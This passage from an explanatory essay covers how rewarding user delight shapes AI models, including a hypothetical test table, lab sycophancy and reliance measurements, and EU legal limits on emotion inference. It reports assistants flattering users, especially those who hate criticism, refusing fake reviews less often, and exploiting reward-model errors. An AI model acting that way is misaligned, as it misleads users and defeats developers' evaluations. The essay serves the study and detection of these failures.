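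*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should offer at least one optional mode optimised for long-term well-being, measured by outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals. Users could choose an assistant that does what they ask, thinks with them or challenges them, and could overrule its objections. Making the mode optional addresses the worry about paternalism, but the users who most need a challenge, such as the excited cheese-seller, may be the least likely to ask for one.

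### How to notice trouble

The most informative measures are usually those that training doesn't reward. In a hypothetical test, a developer trains three versions of an assistant with different weights on users' delight, then asks each about thousands of sellers' business plans. A fifth of the sellers sound excited, and another 2% have a note in the assistant's memory saying that they hate criticism.

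| Measure | No weight on delight | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delight (0–1) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Flaws named, all sellers | 92% | 90% | 84% |
| Flaws named, excited sellers | 90% | 84% | 65% |
| Flaws named, sellers who hate criticism | 91% | 30% | 12% |
| Sound plans wrongly criticised | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals to write fake customer reviews | 97% | 95% | 88% |

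Valid refusals and accuracy on flawed plans both fall steadily as the reward's weight rises, which suggests that the reward is responsible. A developer who tried only one weight couldn't see that pattern, which is also why Meta's test of several weights was useful. Someone who looked only at delight and at how often the assistant wrongly criticised plans would think it had improved.

At a weight of 0.1, about half of the overall two-point fall comes from the 2% of sellers who hate criticism, a problem the developer could miss because the overall fall might seem acceptable. The developer can find it by submitting the same plan twice with different memory notes and comparing the replies. If nobody knows which notes matter, staff can look for what the worst-served users have in common.

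Emotional conversations also need separate tests because they are rare. In Anthropic's study of disempowerment, emotional attachment to the assistant appeared in about 1 in 1,200 interactions, according to The Decoder. A random sample of 10,000 interactions would contain about eight such cases.

Developers can also compare predicted reactions with real ones. In Meta's experiment, the predicted chance of a heart rose by 18% for the milder of the two heart-trained versions and 33% for the stronger one. Actual hearts rose somewhat less in both cases. The margins of error are wide enough to explain both gaps, but a gap that kept growing would suggest that the assistant was learning to exploit errors in the reward model.

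Any test a company uses to choose which model to release becomes a target too. Developers should therefore keep some tests out of those decisions and replace them regularly.

### What the laboratories say they do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that they don't want to maximise engagement for its own sake. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says OpenAI cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people finish what they came to do. The company also tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. That is a reasonable measure for someone who returns with new spreadsheets to work on, but a user who has become dependent on ChatGPT also returns every day.

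OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI still has to decide which time on site is beneficial, and outsiders can't easily check that decision without knowing which signals it rewards and how heavily.

Its tests for emotional reliance are more concrete. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company would add these tests to its standard safety testing for new models. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 150,000 in every 100 million, showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. An updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, according to automated grading, compared with 50% for the previous version.

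What counts as a good reply is partly a matter of opinion, even among professionals. Clinicians who reviewed replies on mental health, suicide and reliance agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model shouldn't encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. OpenAI also trains it to avoid romantic role-play with users under 18 and not to present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the under-18 test of emotional reliance.

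Anthropic has said it wants to avoid AI systems exploiting users' emotions for engagement or revenue at the expense of their well-being. It also examines personal advice separately, starting from a sample of 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training included data on relationship guidance, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving such guidance, and that sycophancy also fell in other subjects.

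### Legal limits and privacy

The EU's AI Act restricts some of the ways a developer could collect emotional reactions. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems in workplaces and schools that infer emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Biometric data includes faces, voices and the way someone types. Elsewhere, the Act allows such systems but classes them as high-risk, and the duties that come with that class apply from December 2027. Organisations that use these systems must already tell the people exposed to them.

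According to the European Commission's guidelines on the ban, the content of written text isn't biometric data. The ban therefore doesn't cover a coding assistant that infers frustration from a typed message such as "Ugh, still broken", and it doesn't cover heart or thumb reactions either. But a coding assistant that inferred frustration from programmers' sighs in an office would generally be illegal in the EU.

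The privacy objection applies to text as well. Someone who confides in an assistant at 2 a.m. is asking for help, not choosing to send feedback as they would by clicking a heart. Storing their inferred moods creates a record of when they are vulnerable, and an assistant with access to that record could learn which users to flatter. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives health information special protection, and weeks of messages labelled "hopeless" might count as health information.

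Developers can reduce the risk by asking permission, deleting individual labels after counting them, and keeping inferred feelings out of the assistant's memory. But deleting the labels makes it harder to check whether the assistant treats a small group of vulnerable users differently, because the developer needs some way to identify those users. Developers can do some of this checking with volunteers and invented user profiles, though these may miss groups that nobody thought to include.
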